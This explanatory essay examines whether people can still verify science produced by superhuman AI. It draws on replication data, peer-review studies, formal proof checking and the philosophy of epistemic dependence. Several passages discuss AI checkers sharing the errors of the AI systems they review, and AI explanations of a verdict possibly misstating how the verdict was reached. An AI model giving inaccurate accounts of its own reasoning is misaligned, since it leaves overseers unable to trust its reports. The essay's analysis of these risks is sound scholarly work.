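# Whether people can still check the science that superhuman AI produces

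## How science catches errors and what AI changes

Science corrects its errors because people other than the author can test a result. Verification is any procedure that tests whether a claimed result is correct, from a colleague reading a manuscript to a second laboratory repeating an experiment. It requires a result in a form that can be tested and someone with the time and skill to test it. AI systems now produce some results faster than people can test them, and a few that hardly anyone can follow. How much that matters depends on what the existing checks do and how well they worked before AI.

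### What each check can find

The author is the first to check the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that every publication system assumes the author has checked the work and takes responsibility for it, and reviewers only provide a second check.

That second look is refereeing, or peer review. An editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who read it and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. *Nature* made outside refereeing mandatory only in 1973, according to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026). Referees work mainly from the text, where they can spot a conclusion that goes beyond the data, a missing control group, a wrong statistical test or a gap in an argument.

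Researchers can plant errors in papers to measure how often referees catch them. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a trial with 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, who received papers containing nine major and five minor deliberate errors. The referees found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review.

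Proofs may get even less attention. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports, from its author's experience, that few referees in economic theory read the proofs at all. That is one person's impression, but there is stronger evidence from computer science that mistakes get through. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly selected published papers on AI. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them and marked 86 as more substantive, an average of more than one per paper.

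Some errors leave no trace in a paper's text. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a set of AI reviewers. Seven errors got past every reviewer, and in all seven cases Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. Human readers face the same obstacle. They can't see a failed experiment that the author left out, and carefully invented data look like real data.

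Reproduction means rerunning a study's own code on its own data to see whether they produce the reported numbers. This catches programming slips, copying errors and undocumented steps, but it cannot catch a biased sample or a fluke, because running the same code on the same flawed data gives the same flawed answer.

The best recent figures come from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to study the credibility of social and behavioural science. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), from the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated much of the work, reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers tested 143 papers and reproduced the results of 74% at least approximately and 54% precisely. These figures were 91% and 77% when the original authors had shared both data and code,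 but only 38% and 11% when the testers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

SCORE also had at least five analysts reanalyse the original data from each of 100 papers in whatever way they thought reasonable. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original result, though 74% reached the same conclusion. A published number can therefore depend a good deal on one analyst's choices even when the arithmetic is correct.

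Replication tests the same claim again with new data or a new experiment. It can expose flukes, biased samples and effects that appear in only one laboratory. But it costs far more than reading a paper or rerunning its analysis, and its results are harder to interpret than they seem. Two studies are never identical, so when the second doesn't reproduce the first's result, the original may have been wrong, the replication may have been badly designed, or a seemingly unimportant difference may have mattered.

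Besides these deliberate tests, science catches errors without anyone organising it, when other scientists build on a false result and their own work eventually stops making sense. This finds errors that no referee would think to look for. But it covers only results that people use, it doesn't show which of several assumptions is wrong, and it is slow. Cory-Wright warns in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that without rigorous verification, minor errors can compound into years of wasted effort.

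Passing one of these checks is only weak evidence that a finding would pass another. The Center for Open Science reported that the SCORE researchers found only weak relations among their measures of repeatability and credibility. The researchers concluded that there is probably no general shortcut to establishing validity.

### The record before AI

The usual baseline is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. (The title uses "reproducibility", but the standard term for this is now "replication".) Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, meaning results that would be unlikely if there were no real effect, compared with 36% of the replications. Effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the originals. Other measures of success gave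 different rates. The replicators judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, and 47% of the original effect sizes fell within the replication's margin of error.

Those numbers are more than a decade old and cover one discipline. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports the broader replication arm of SCORE, which tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. By the same criterion of statistical significance in the original direction, 49.3% of papers replicated. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, which fell from about 6% to about 1% for the typical finding.

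Here again, the share of papers that "replicated" depends on the definition. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Findings also fail to replicate outside the social sciences. When cancer biologists and the psychologist Brian Nosek's group repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, fewer than half of the results held up, according to The New York Times (2026).

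A replication can fail even when the original finding is true, so these results don't show that half of published findings are false. Tyner and colleagues list several possible reasons, including false negatives and their own selection of only positive results, some of which will look weaker the second time by chance alone. They also stress that every replication involves a judgement about what the original claim was. For example, a repeat of a 2009 study that used President Obama as its stimulus could use Obama again or the current president. But most of their replications were large enough to detect an effect of the size first reported. Many of the original papers probably overstated a real effect, and others probably reported one that didn't exist.

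Nosek took the 2015 results as good news because they showed a research community correcting itself. The Psychologist reported that volunteers had done the work for little individual credit. His view is fair, but this kind of checking takes many people and many years. The SCORE replication paper has 292 authors and tested 164 papers, some eight to seventeen years after they were published. Journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code, so newer papers may do better.

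AI therefore enters a system that already missed many errors. Human science never met the standard of having colleagues test every result, so anyone who holds AI-made science to it is asking for more than human science achieved. The same record also shows that scientists had little spare capacity to check more work.

### How a human check fails

People can fail to check a result because there are too many results, because the result is too hard to follow, or because they rely on the system that produced it to check it. These problems need different remedies, but people discussing AI and science often treat them as one.

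AI agents can produce research faster than people can review it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents (language models connected to tools and run in a loop) a topic or a whole field and told them to make correct, useful progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in what they had checked so far, but even they had not yet checked everything. This leaves a large verification gap, the difference between the results produced and the results anyone has independently checked, though the work need not be especially difficult. More reviewers would help, and so would checking a well-chosen sample.

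More reviewers don't help if none of them can follow the argument. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that a version of its model Claude had made progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain points of a mathematical function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. The model proved that more than 66% of them do; the best earlier figure was about 42%. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, it wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics in the process, or some 23 million words. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, and reviewers examined specific gaps. The proof was then written in Lean, a proof assistant, which checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. People did get this result into checkable form, but doing so took a good deal of work that ordinary refereeing does not include.

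A check is independent when its errors are not tied to those of whoever produced the result. A lack of independence is harder to notice than a missing check, because a check still takes place. Suppose an author and a referee each miss 30% of the mistakes in a paper. If they miss mistakes at random and independently of each other, 9% get past both. If they miss exactly the same ones, 30% do, and the referee makes people more confident in the paper without catching anything new. Such correlated errors, which two systems tend to make on the same cases, also occur among people with the same training. AI makes it easy for authors and referees to share them. A Stanford study found that referees had written 17% of peer reviews with AI, according to *Yapay zeka bilimi baltalayabilir mi?*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber. When such a referee reviews a paper that a similar model helped to write,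 the author and referee may together provide little more than one opinion.

Mo adds that AI weakens authors' accountability, a loss that goes beyond any single check. Refereeing assumes that others can question an author and, if necessary, exclude them from the profession. An AI agent has no reputation to protect, and its explanation of an answer may not match the process that produced it. Mo accepts that human scientists can't fully explain their own reasoning either, but argues that people trust human explanations because unreliable ones carry consequences.

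### Truth, understanding and the word "superhuman"

It need not matter where an idea came from. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which people arrive at ideas by any route, including dreams and accidents, from the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas hold. Mo gives the example of work on knots by the AI company DeepMind and a group of mathematicians. A neural network found patterns that suggested conjectures, and the mathematicians proved theorems. The network's workings stayed opaque, but this did not make the theorems less secure.

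Justification can let people know that a result is true, understand why it is true, or both. A proof assistant can show that a theorem is true even if no person has grasped it, and a clinical trial can establish that a drug works while its mechanism remains unknown. Whether people can still check AI's science is mainly a question about knowing that results are true. Understanding helps with this, because a person who sees why a result holds is better placed to notice when a related claim does not.

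"Superhuman" means better than any human expert at a particular task, and a system can be superhuman at one task and poor at another. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted 200 million structures, far more than any laboratory could produce. But Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures from one family of receptors, which found that AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, got the overall architecture right and often misplaced the small molecules that bind to the receptors. Claude's result on the zeta function went well past the human record but did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Producing results and checking them are also separate tasks, so a system that is superhuman at producing results may have no skill at checking them.

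AI output in several sciences already exceeds what experts can readily check, mostly because there is so much of it. In structural biology, experiments can confirm only a small part of AlphaFold's predictions. In materials science, a DeepMind model proposed more than two million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them promising candidates for synthesis, according to a BBC report cited in enikos.gr's *«Πόλεμος» μαθηματικών και φόβοι ότι η επιστημονική έρευνα χάνει την αξιοπιστία της*. Two University of California chemists examined a random sample and concluded that many were minor variants of known materials; DeepMind replied that small changes in composition can have large technological uses. In machine learning, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to a single conference, ICLR 2027, at 60,000. In mathematics, the difficulty of the results is a problem as well as their number. OpenAI's proof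 about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, announced in September 2026, was still awaiting full independent review later that month.

These fields are not equally exposed, because they have different checks available when reading fails. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks these checks, with formal proof at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below it, and human judgement and then a model's own opinion near the bottom. The paper also examines 24 automated research systems, most of them in computing. Of these, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the execution records that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

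## The case that human checking is being lost

The pessimists' complaint is not just that reviewers have too much to read. They expect people to lose the ability to find errors in AI-made science, and they doubt it will be easy to get back. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, comes closest to making the whole argument. He works at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and his text is an essay without data of its own. Other writers supply parts of the case, often for different reasons. Put together, it has five premises:

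1. Science corrects its errors only if whoever checks a result makes different mistakes from whoever produced it.
2. AI output grows faster than people can check it.
3. As AI takes over research work, fewer people get the practice that would make them able to check it.
4. AI checkers can't fill the gap, because they tend to make the same mistakes as AI producers.
5. Errors that nobody catches enter the literature, and from there the data on which companies train later models.

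If all five hold, errors pile up while the number of people who could find them shrinks.

### A backlog or a lasting loss

A growing volume of results doesn't by itself show that human checking is being lost. If a field has the people to check 100 results a year and its output rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the checked share falls from 10% to 1%, and many errors go uncorrected for longer. But the field can still check any result that matters enough, and it can still estimate its error rate. If 20% of the results are wrong, a random sample of 100 will usually give an estimate between about 12% and 28%, whether the field published 1,000 results or 10,000. The unchecked results are a backlog that money or patience can reduce.

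The loss lasts only if the premises about skill and shared error also both hold. If people lose the skill but AI checkers make different mistakes from AI producers, science still corrects its errors, though people no longer do the correcting. If AI checkers share the producers' mistakes but people keep the skill, people can check a sample by hand, see what the AI checkers miss and stop trusting them on those points. If both premises hold, nobody can notice the errors that the AI checkers miss. The fifth premise makes this worse over time, because models from rival companies that learned from the same false paper will tend to agree about it.

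### More results than anyone can read

The best-known protest came on 11 September 2026, when 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof, which thousands of AI agents produced by working in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The medallists object that AI companies use famous problems to measure their models, whereas mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration.

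The declaration is mostly about understanding and credit rather than error. But Vanguardia's *Alertan 25 ganadores de la Medalla Fields del choque entre la IA* reports that its signatories also warn that producing true-or-false statements ever faster can make results harder to check and to connect with earlier work. Pachter's *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) quotes them as adding that companies rush to announce solutions, with no time for a proper write-up. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that a broader group of mathematicians had warned in June, in the Leiden Declaration, of plausible but wrong proofs that people would struggle to verify.

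The complaint about write-ups soon looked justified. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 research papers at once. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) writes that the papers contain some tremendous ideas but are atrociously written, and that some are wrong. Badly written papers take longer to check, so a release like this increases both the number of papers to check and the time each one takes.

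Jeannot extends the point to science as a whole. He argues that human reviewers could not evaluate ten times the current volume of papers, and that using AI reviewers only raises the question of who evaluates the AI.

The imbalance is older than AI, though. It is the central subject of *Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The rate of publication grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but the measures of scientific progress they survey are flat or falling. They suspect that the volume of papers is part of the cause. A scientist can read only so many, so when more are published, attention goes to work that is already well known. They compare speeding up production with AI to adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth.

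Checking is one of the bottlenecks in science. Referees rarely look at a paper's code, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite work that found errors in the use of machine learning affecting more than 600 papers in 30 fields, all before generative AI. They admit that their measures of progress are rough. One index of "disruptive" research, for example, doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive. They also think scientific norms will catch up in the long run, so they don't predict a permanent loss. Their essay therefore supports the premise about volume much better than it supports the pessimists' conclusion.

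To refute that premise, someone would have to show that the share of AI-made results independently checked within, say, a year held steady while output grew. The share could hold steady because checking became easier, or because journals and universities refused to count unchecked work.

Some results may remain uncheckable however many checkers there are. Jeannot fears that researchers without advanced AI won't be able to replicate, or even fully read, what better-equipped institutions produce, and so won't be able to correct it. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that mathematics is the exception, because anyone can check a proof without the prover's permission. In every other discipline, he says, researchers who want to check an AI company's claims must ask the company for access, which it can quietly withdraw. This is too broad, since a laboratory can synthesise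 a proposed material without seeing the model that proposed it. But it does apply where the evidence for a claim is held inside a company's system.

The medallists describe their field's troubles as part of a wider problem for science and the creative professions. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, calls this treating mathematics as a test case. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case for checking. If people could no longer check it, most other sciences would probably be in worse trouble, but their still being able to check it would be little evidence that they could check biology.

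### Fewer people who could check

People who can spot a bad proof usually learned how by trying to write good ones, often without success. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He got nowhere, but he noticed a pattern in the differences between successive cubes, which helped him understand that topic far better when his teachers later reached it. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, declined to sign because he thinks mathematicians who care most about solving problems are no less right than those who care most about concepts. But he agrees with the signatories that people learn a lot from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. The premise that people learn to check proofs by trying to write them depends on this.

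In the translation printed in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, the medallists describe training in a field as a way to develop understanding and the ability to ask new questions, not only to produce answers. Suitable problems may also run short. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), Tao writes that AI users are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour of someone's project can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it first. Bumiller's *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* reports that, after the October release, Tao said the rush was hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work.

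Jeannot adds that budget decisions could erode people's ability to check AI research. A doctoral supervisor passes on habits that nobody can fully write down, including a feel for when to trust a result. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a student three years, a university may hire fewer students and buy more computing. Output rises at first, but years later there are fewer trained scientists, and eventually too few with the expertise to evaluate and correct the AI systems. This process is hard to stop because each decision is reasonable on its own.

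Something similar has happened without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how William Thurston, as a young mathematician, proved the main theorems about foliations, a way of slicing a space into layers. Others concluded that he was leaving little to prove, and graduate students stopped entering the field, though Thurston thought plenty of approachable questions remained. Decades later, he believed that few mathematicians understood the theory as well as its specialists once had. He attributed this partly to his own writing, which newcomers found hard to follow, and partly to a system that gives credit for proving theorems and little for understanding them. The AI papers that Calegari describes have the same two problems. Thurston's is only one case, and parts of the theory still thrive, but it shows that a burst of correct results can leave fewer people able to judge the next one.

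Scientists may not notice that they are losing the ability to check AI's work. In their 2024 *Nature* article, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe scientists who use AI to search the literature, stand in for human subjects, analyse data or judge papers, and who come to believe they understand more than they do. These scientists may also think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or believe the tools are free of any point of view. The first illusion matters most to the argument that human checking is being lost, because a researcher who wrongly thinks she follows a result will approve it instead of looking for help.

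In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that this demands too much understanding. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a sort of periodic table of symmetries, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Building on formally verified AI proofs would, in his view, simply extend this practice. Nguyen is right that no individual ever understood everything, but different people wrote the parts of the classification and other people could read them. His example shows that checkers can divide up the work, but it doesn't show that a field can manage without them.

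Collas partly agrees with Nguyen. He says machines can now take over responsibility for correctness, which he considers the less demanding half of the work. The harder half is reading a proof, repairing it, teaching it and turning it into something others can build on, and he argues that the supply of people who do this is shrinking. People still have to do some of the checking, because no machine certifies that a formal statement says what its author meant. If Collas is right, the skill premise matters less for verifying each step of a proof than for judging what the proof establishes.

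Several critics blame the mathematics profession rather than AI. Pachter says that mathematicians were already failing to nurture students and ideas. Levent Doğan, the other contributor to Proofs and Prompts, finds it strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. Calegari points out that mathematicians have far more control over hiring, publishing and the training of students than over companies worth trillions of dollars. These replies don't show that the skill of checking will survive, but they do show that its survival depends partly on what universities choose to do.

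Two findings together would refute the case that human checking is being lost. The first is that researchers who trained with AI, when working without it, find as many planted errors as comparable researchers who trained before AI. Skill experiments have only begun to make this comparison. The second is that the number of people entering each field with this ability has not fallen.

### Checkers that make the same mistake

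Jeannot argues that the scientific method catches mistakes because the people who produce results and the people who check them differ in their equipment, training and incentives. In a fully automated pipeline, agents built on the same model propose the hypothesis, design the experiment, collect and analyse the data, and validate the result. If that model tends to treat ten measurements from one mouse as if they came from ten mice, which makes weak effects look significant, it will design and analyse the study that way, and a copy acting as referee will miss the error. Jeannot says that having a second system of the same kind repeat the study would not really test the result, since it would repeat the error too. Messeri and Crockett raise a related worry about scientific "monocultures", in which everyone relies on the same tools and so becomes vulnerable to the same errors.

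Jeannot makes human science look better than it was when he calls its errors largely uncorrelated. Psychologists with similar training and methods published many findings that later failed to replicate. He answers that real-world results and independent laboratories eventually exposed such errors, whereas AI will produce too much for people to replicate more than a fraction of it, so his argument again depends on volume.

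His essay also contains a tension. He lists, as one advantage of AI, that it is free from the confirmation biases that mislead whole communities of scientists. If that is true, AI systems and people make different mistakes, and a person checking an AI may be more independent than a scientist checking a colleague from the same school of thought. This favours mixed teams over all-human or all-AI ones. It also makes the skill premise more important, because a mixed team needs people who are still skilled enough to contribute.

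An experimenter could test whether AI checkers share the producers' errors by giving the checkers papers with known mistakes, some from the same model and some from elsewhere, and comparing what they miss. If they caught their own model's mistakes as often as equally difficult ones from other sources, the fourth premise would fail. The premise could also hold for copies of one model and fail for models from different companies. Jeannot makes his echo claim only for systems that share an underlying architecture.

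The first premise is harder to refute, because a checker who makes all of the producer's mistakes will find none of them, but the word "only" is doubtful. A field whose members all shared the same training and methods might still correct itself because bridges fell or patients failed to recover. Contact with the world would then have exposed the errors that the checkers missed. Jeannot accepts this and calls contact with nature the ultimate check, but he worries that automation puts more and more machinery between people and the raw measurements. The premise survives if nature counts as one of the checkers, but the pessimists then have to show that AI systems can be wrong about nature for a long time without visible harm.

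On the fifth premise, Jeannot argues that a flawed result in a new model's training data becomes an assumption behind its later hypotheses and experiments, so research drifts from reality without any single step appearing to cause it. Human scientists also inherit errors from the literature, but they read different papers at different times, while retraining can pass the same error to every user of a model at once. Researchers could test this by counting how often later papers and models repeat results already known to be false. The premise would fail if corrections spread as fast as the original errors, or if companies reliably removed retracted work from their training data.

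## The case that science can rely on checks no person performs

A chemist who looks up a melting point doesn't measure it again, and probably knows nothing about the person who measured it. No scientist has ever checked more than a small part of what they rely on. People who are relaxed about AI-made science start from this fact and argue that science has worked anyway because its ways of checking are reliable. They judge a check by how many errors it finds, so they consider a machine that finds more errors than a person to be the better checker.

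### What scientists take on trust

The philosopher John Hardwig worked out the underlying argument in *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985). He argues that a person with no evidence for a claim has good reasons to believe it if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has done the necessary research. This holds even if they could never collect or understand the evidence themselves. Hardwig believed in relativity on this basis, having been unable to master first-year calculus. If such beliefs were irrational, he says, people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

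Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment from the early 1980s whose report had 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five regional groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it.

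Hardwig suggests that either individuals can know a result "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or only the community knows it. Almassi notes in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) that Hardwig was still making the underlying observation in 1991 and 1994, that he believed many things for which he had no evidence. Critics object that an expert's word is itself a kind of evidence. Hardwig had anticipated this objection, and replied that the reasons of a person who trusts an expert would still depend on the expert's reasons.

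He also required that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence, because no number of people trusting each other can establish that a claim is true. This condition matters a great deal for AI.

Mathematicians use the classification of finite simple groups without having read its proof, which is too long for any one person to absorb. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and a simple group is one that can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number can't be factored. The theorem lists every finite simple group.

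This chain broke in 1983, when Daniel Gorenstein, who led the project, announced that the proof was complete. He had been misinformed about one large case, the "quasithin" groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with more than a thousand further pages. By then, mathematicians had relied for two decades on a theorem that nobody had fully proved. The theorem turned out to be true, and some people still knew the field well enough to see what was missing and supply it.

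### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) sets out the structure of the proof. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needed a fifth colour. Appel and Haken identified a finite set of configurations, at least one of which must appear in any such map. A computer then checked that none of these configurations can appear in such a map, so no counterexample exists.

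The computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem required checking 1,834 configurations, which took more than a month of continuous computing, according to Duede and Davey (2024) in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. No person can go through the check step by step, and nobody has since found a proof that a person could check without a computer. Some mathematicians complained that the argument amounted to "the computer says so". Others asked how that differed from believing a theorem because John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, said it was true.

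The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the complaint precise in 1979. Philosophers had usually taken mathematical knowledge to be a priori, meaning that it rests on reasoning alone. But Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true results. Because this is a claim about equipment, only experience can support it. He concluded that people do know the theorem, but in the way they know the result of an experiment.

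This objection barely weakens the optimists' case. Tymoczko accepted that a computation nobody can survey had produced knowledge, and disputed only what kind of knowledge it was. Outside mathematics, nearly all scientific knowledge already depends on the reliability of instruments, so a biologist can accept all of Tymoczko's argument and still use machine checks.

Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that the knowledge is a priori. Duede and Davey explain his argument by comparing the computer with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof uses a lemma she remembers proving that morning. She doesn't test her memory first, and her paper contains no premise about its reliability. Burge holds that people are entitled to trust memory unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that they may accept a computer's print-out on similar terms, as they accept another person's intelligible statement. They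 lose this entitlement if they learn that the machine was faulty.

Burge's argument works only if the program does what its users would have done themselves. Appel and Haken could say at any moment which configuration the computer was examining and by what method. They also recalled that their program had devised compound strategies, many of them cleverer than any they would have tried, which makes it sound less like a mechanical assistant. But that cleverness went into searching for a proof, and fixed rules can determine whether what the search finds works.

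People could examine the procedure, so they could also correct it. Within a few years Ulrich Schmidt, at the university in Aachen, found an error in it, and Appel and Haken published a corrected account in 1989.

Burge contrasts the program with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good enough track record would justify believing the genius, but only in the way that past success justifies trusting a weather forecaster. Duede and Davey compare neural networks to this genius. They imagine a network that learned from examples to tell which graphs can be coloured with four colours, and that has never made a mistake in testing. Its output on the 1,834 cases would still not give anyone mathematical knowledge, because nobody could say what procedure it had followed.

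To get round the problem, they also propose that the network write out a proof and that a transparent program check every step as a person would. The check then provides the justification, even if the network is opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read. This is the strongest form of the optimists' case, because it works however strange or superhuman the producer is, but it applies only to results for which such a checker exists.

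### Three mathematicians on machine proofs

The Fields medallists' declaration of September 2026 drew several replies from mathematicians who are more at ease with AI. They don't all defend the same position.

Timothy Nguyen comes closest to saying that people can step back from checking. In his reply, published by Proofs and Prompts, he describes how the idea of a valid proof kept changing, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and then to computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups. He sees AI proofs as the next stage. He says interpreting one may take "a village of mathematicians" and thinks this could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and points out that finding one's longitude was once a great scientific problem, but satellite navigation now solves it for people with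 no expertise.

Navigation is a favorable example, though, because a driver whose receiver is wrong by a mile finds out at the next junction. A false lemma can sit in the literature for years before anything built on it fails. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, also argues that even people who only want answers need understanding, because without it they can't work out what they need to know. A checker can confirm an answer without anyone noticing that the question was badly chosen.

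Gowers defends something narrower, the standing of mathematicians who care most about solving problems, and he agrees with the medallists that the field is in crisis. He has had early access to OpenAI's models but has never taken its money, and AI's success has removed one of the main reasons for his Cambridge group to exist. The group was trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it, and language models now prove such theorems without any of its insights. A prover built on the group's plan might have had the transparency that Burge required. The provers that succeeded don't have it, so confidence in their results has to come from checking the output.

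Jeremy Avigad wants machines to check proofs so that people stay in charge. He directs an American institute that promotes computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, so he has a professional stake in these tools. He expects that AI will soon prove theorems better than people can. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026), he values mathematics partly because it lets people demand justifications from AI in a form they can "check, query, and audit independently".

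Avigad doesn't think a machine's confirmation of a proof is worth much by itself. Volunteers spent almost two years translating Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions into Lean, and then the company Math Inc. used its AI agent to finish the job. Avigad calls the formal proof, on its own, "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem. The volunteers wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library for later work. By the same reasoning, a formal check is worth most where people can't settle the matter themselves, which is where the optimists want to use it.

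In his later essay, *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad is more guarded about what any automatic check can cover. He writes that AI separates solving problems from understanding them, and that people still have to choose the problems and judge which solutions are good. His example is Bernhard Riemann's lecture on the foundations of geometry, which Einstein's general relativity drew on decades later. No training procedure that rewards successful outcomes could have scored Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and came too late. A proof assistant couldn't have scored them either, since it only tests whether a theorem follows and can't assess the theorem's importance.

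### When the last link is a machine

Hardwig's chains of deference ended in people whom others could question, who had reputations to lose, and who mostly made their mistakes independently. If a machine takes the last place in the chain, these three safeguards may be lost, even though the rest of science keeps deferring to authority as before.

Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, shows how much readers rely on what they know of the people behind a proof. Lipton, a computer scientist, tended to believe the Appel–Haken proof although he had no first-hand knowledge of it. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming. He also admired Haken for crediting earlier mathematicians with four-fifths of the work, and wrote that "someone like that deserves to be right."

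Competence may not be enough to make experts trustworthy. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, takes from feminist philosophy an account on which they must also be responsive to the people who depend on them, because experts have power over others and can abuse it. Hardwig allowed a layperson to reject an expert's view on the ground that the expert was biased or lying. He thought bias mattered less among peers, since "they will be found out". That depends on there being peers, and if an AI system's work is beyond every human expert, then human experts are all laypeople in relation to it.

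Optimists reasonably reply that character and reputation are useful only because they correlate with being right, and that the correlation is loose. Haken's modesty was no evidence about his program. A much better reason to believe the four-color theorem came in 1996, when Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a new proof with a separate computation. The *BMJ*'s referees were accountable for their work, but they caught only about a third of the major errors planted to test them. Researchers can test a machine checker on thousands of planted errors, far more than a referee would sit through, and anyone can repeat the test.

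That reply succeeds only if someone has run the tests, and an overall accuracy score is not enough. For example, a person who doubts a colleague's result can ask her how she got it. When there is no colleague to ask, the nearest substitute is a record complete enough for an outsider to find the disputed step and test it with different tools. An AI reviewer's explanation of its own verdict is not an adequate substitute, because it may be inaccurate.

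Reputation gives people a reason to take care and gives others information about their past performance. Published error rates can supply that information. If a checker catches all of 300 randomly chosen errors, it probably misses fewer than about 1% of errors of that kind. But a company can replace the model behind the checker overnight, and the old score then describes a system that nobody is using. The reason to take care has to come from a company, laboratory or journal that vouches for the checker and suffers the consequences when it fails.

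A checker and a producer need to be tested together to show whether their errors are separate. Suppose a checker misses 2% of the mistakes that people make and 40% of those that a particular AI system makes. Its record on human papers would look excellent but would be nearly useless for judging how well it checks that system's work. Mathematicians already want several experts to check a proof before they build on it. Andersen and colleagues explain this habit as protection against error, according to the Diversity Reading List's *epistemic dependence* entry. Several copies of one model would not give the same protection.

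All these tests use cases where people already know the right answer, and the optimists need the results to carry over to cases where nobody does. There is a good argument that they will for a program that applies fixed rules, because the rules are the same at step ten million as at step ten. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, mentions the recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, so such programs can now check some very deep proofs. That argument doesn't apply to an AI model that reads a biology paper and judges it sound. The model is in the position of Burge's genius, and its accuracy on easy papers may not predict its accuracy on hard ones. A better test would be to record its verdicts on hard papers and compare them with the results of later experiments.

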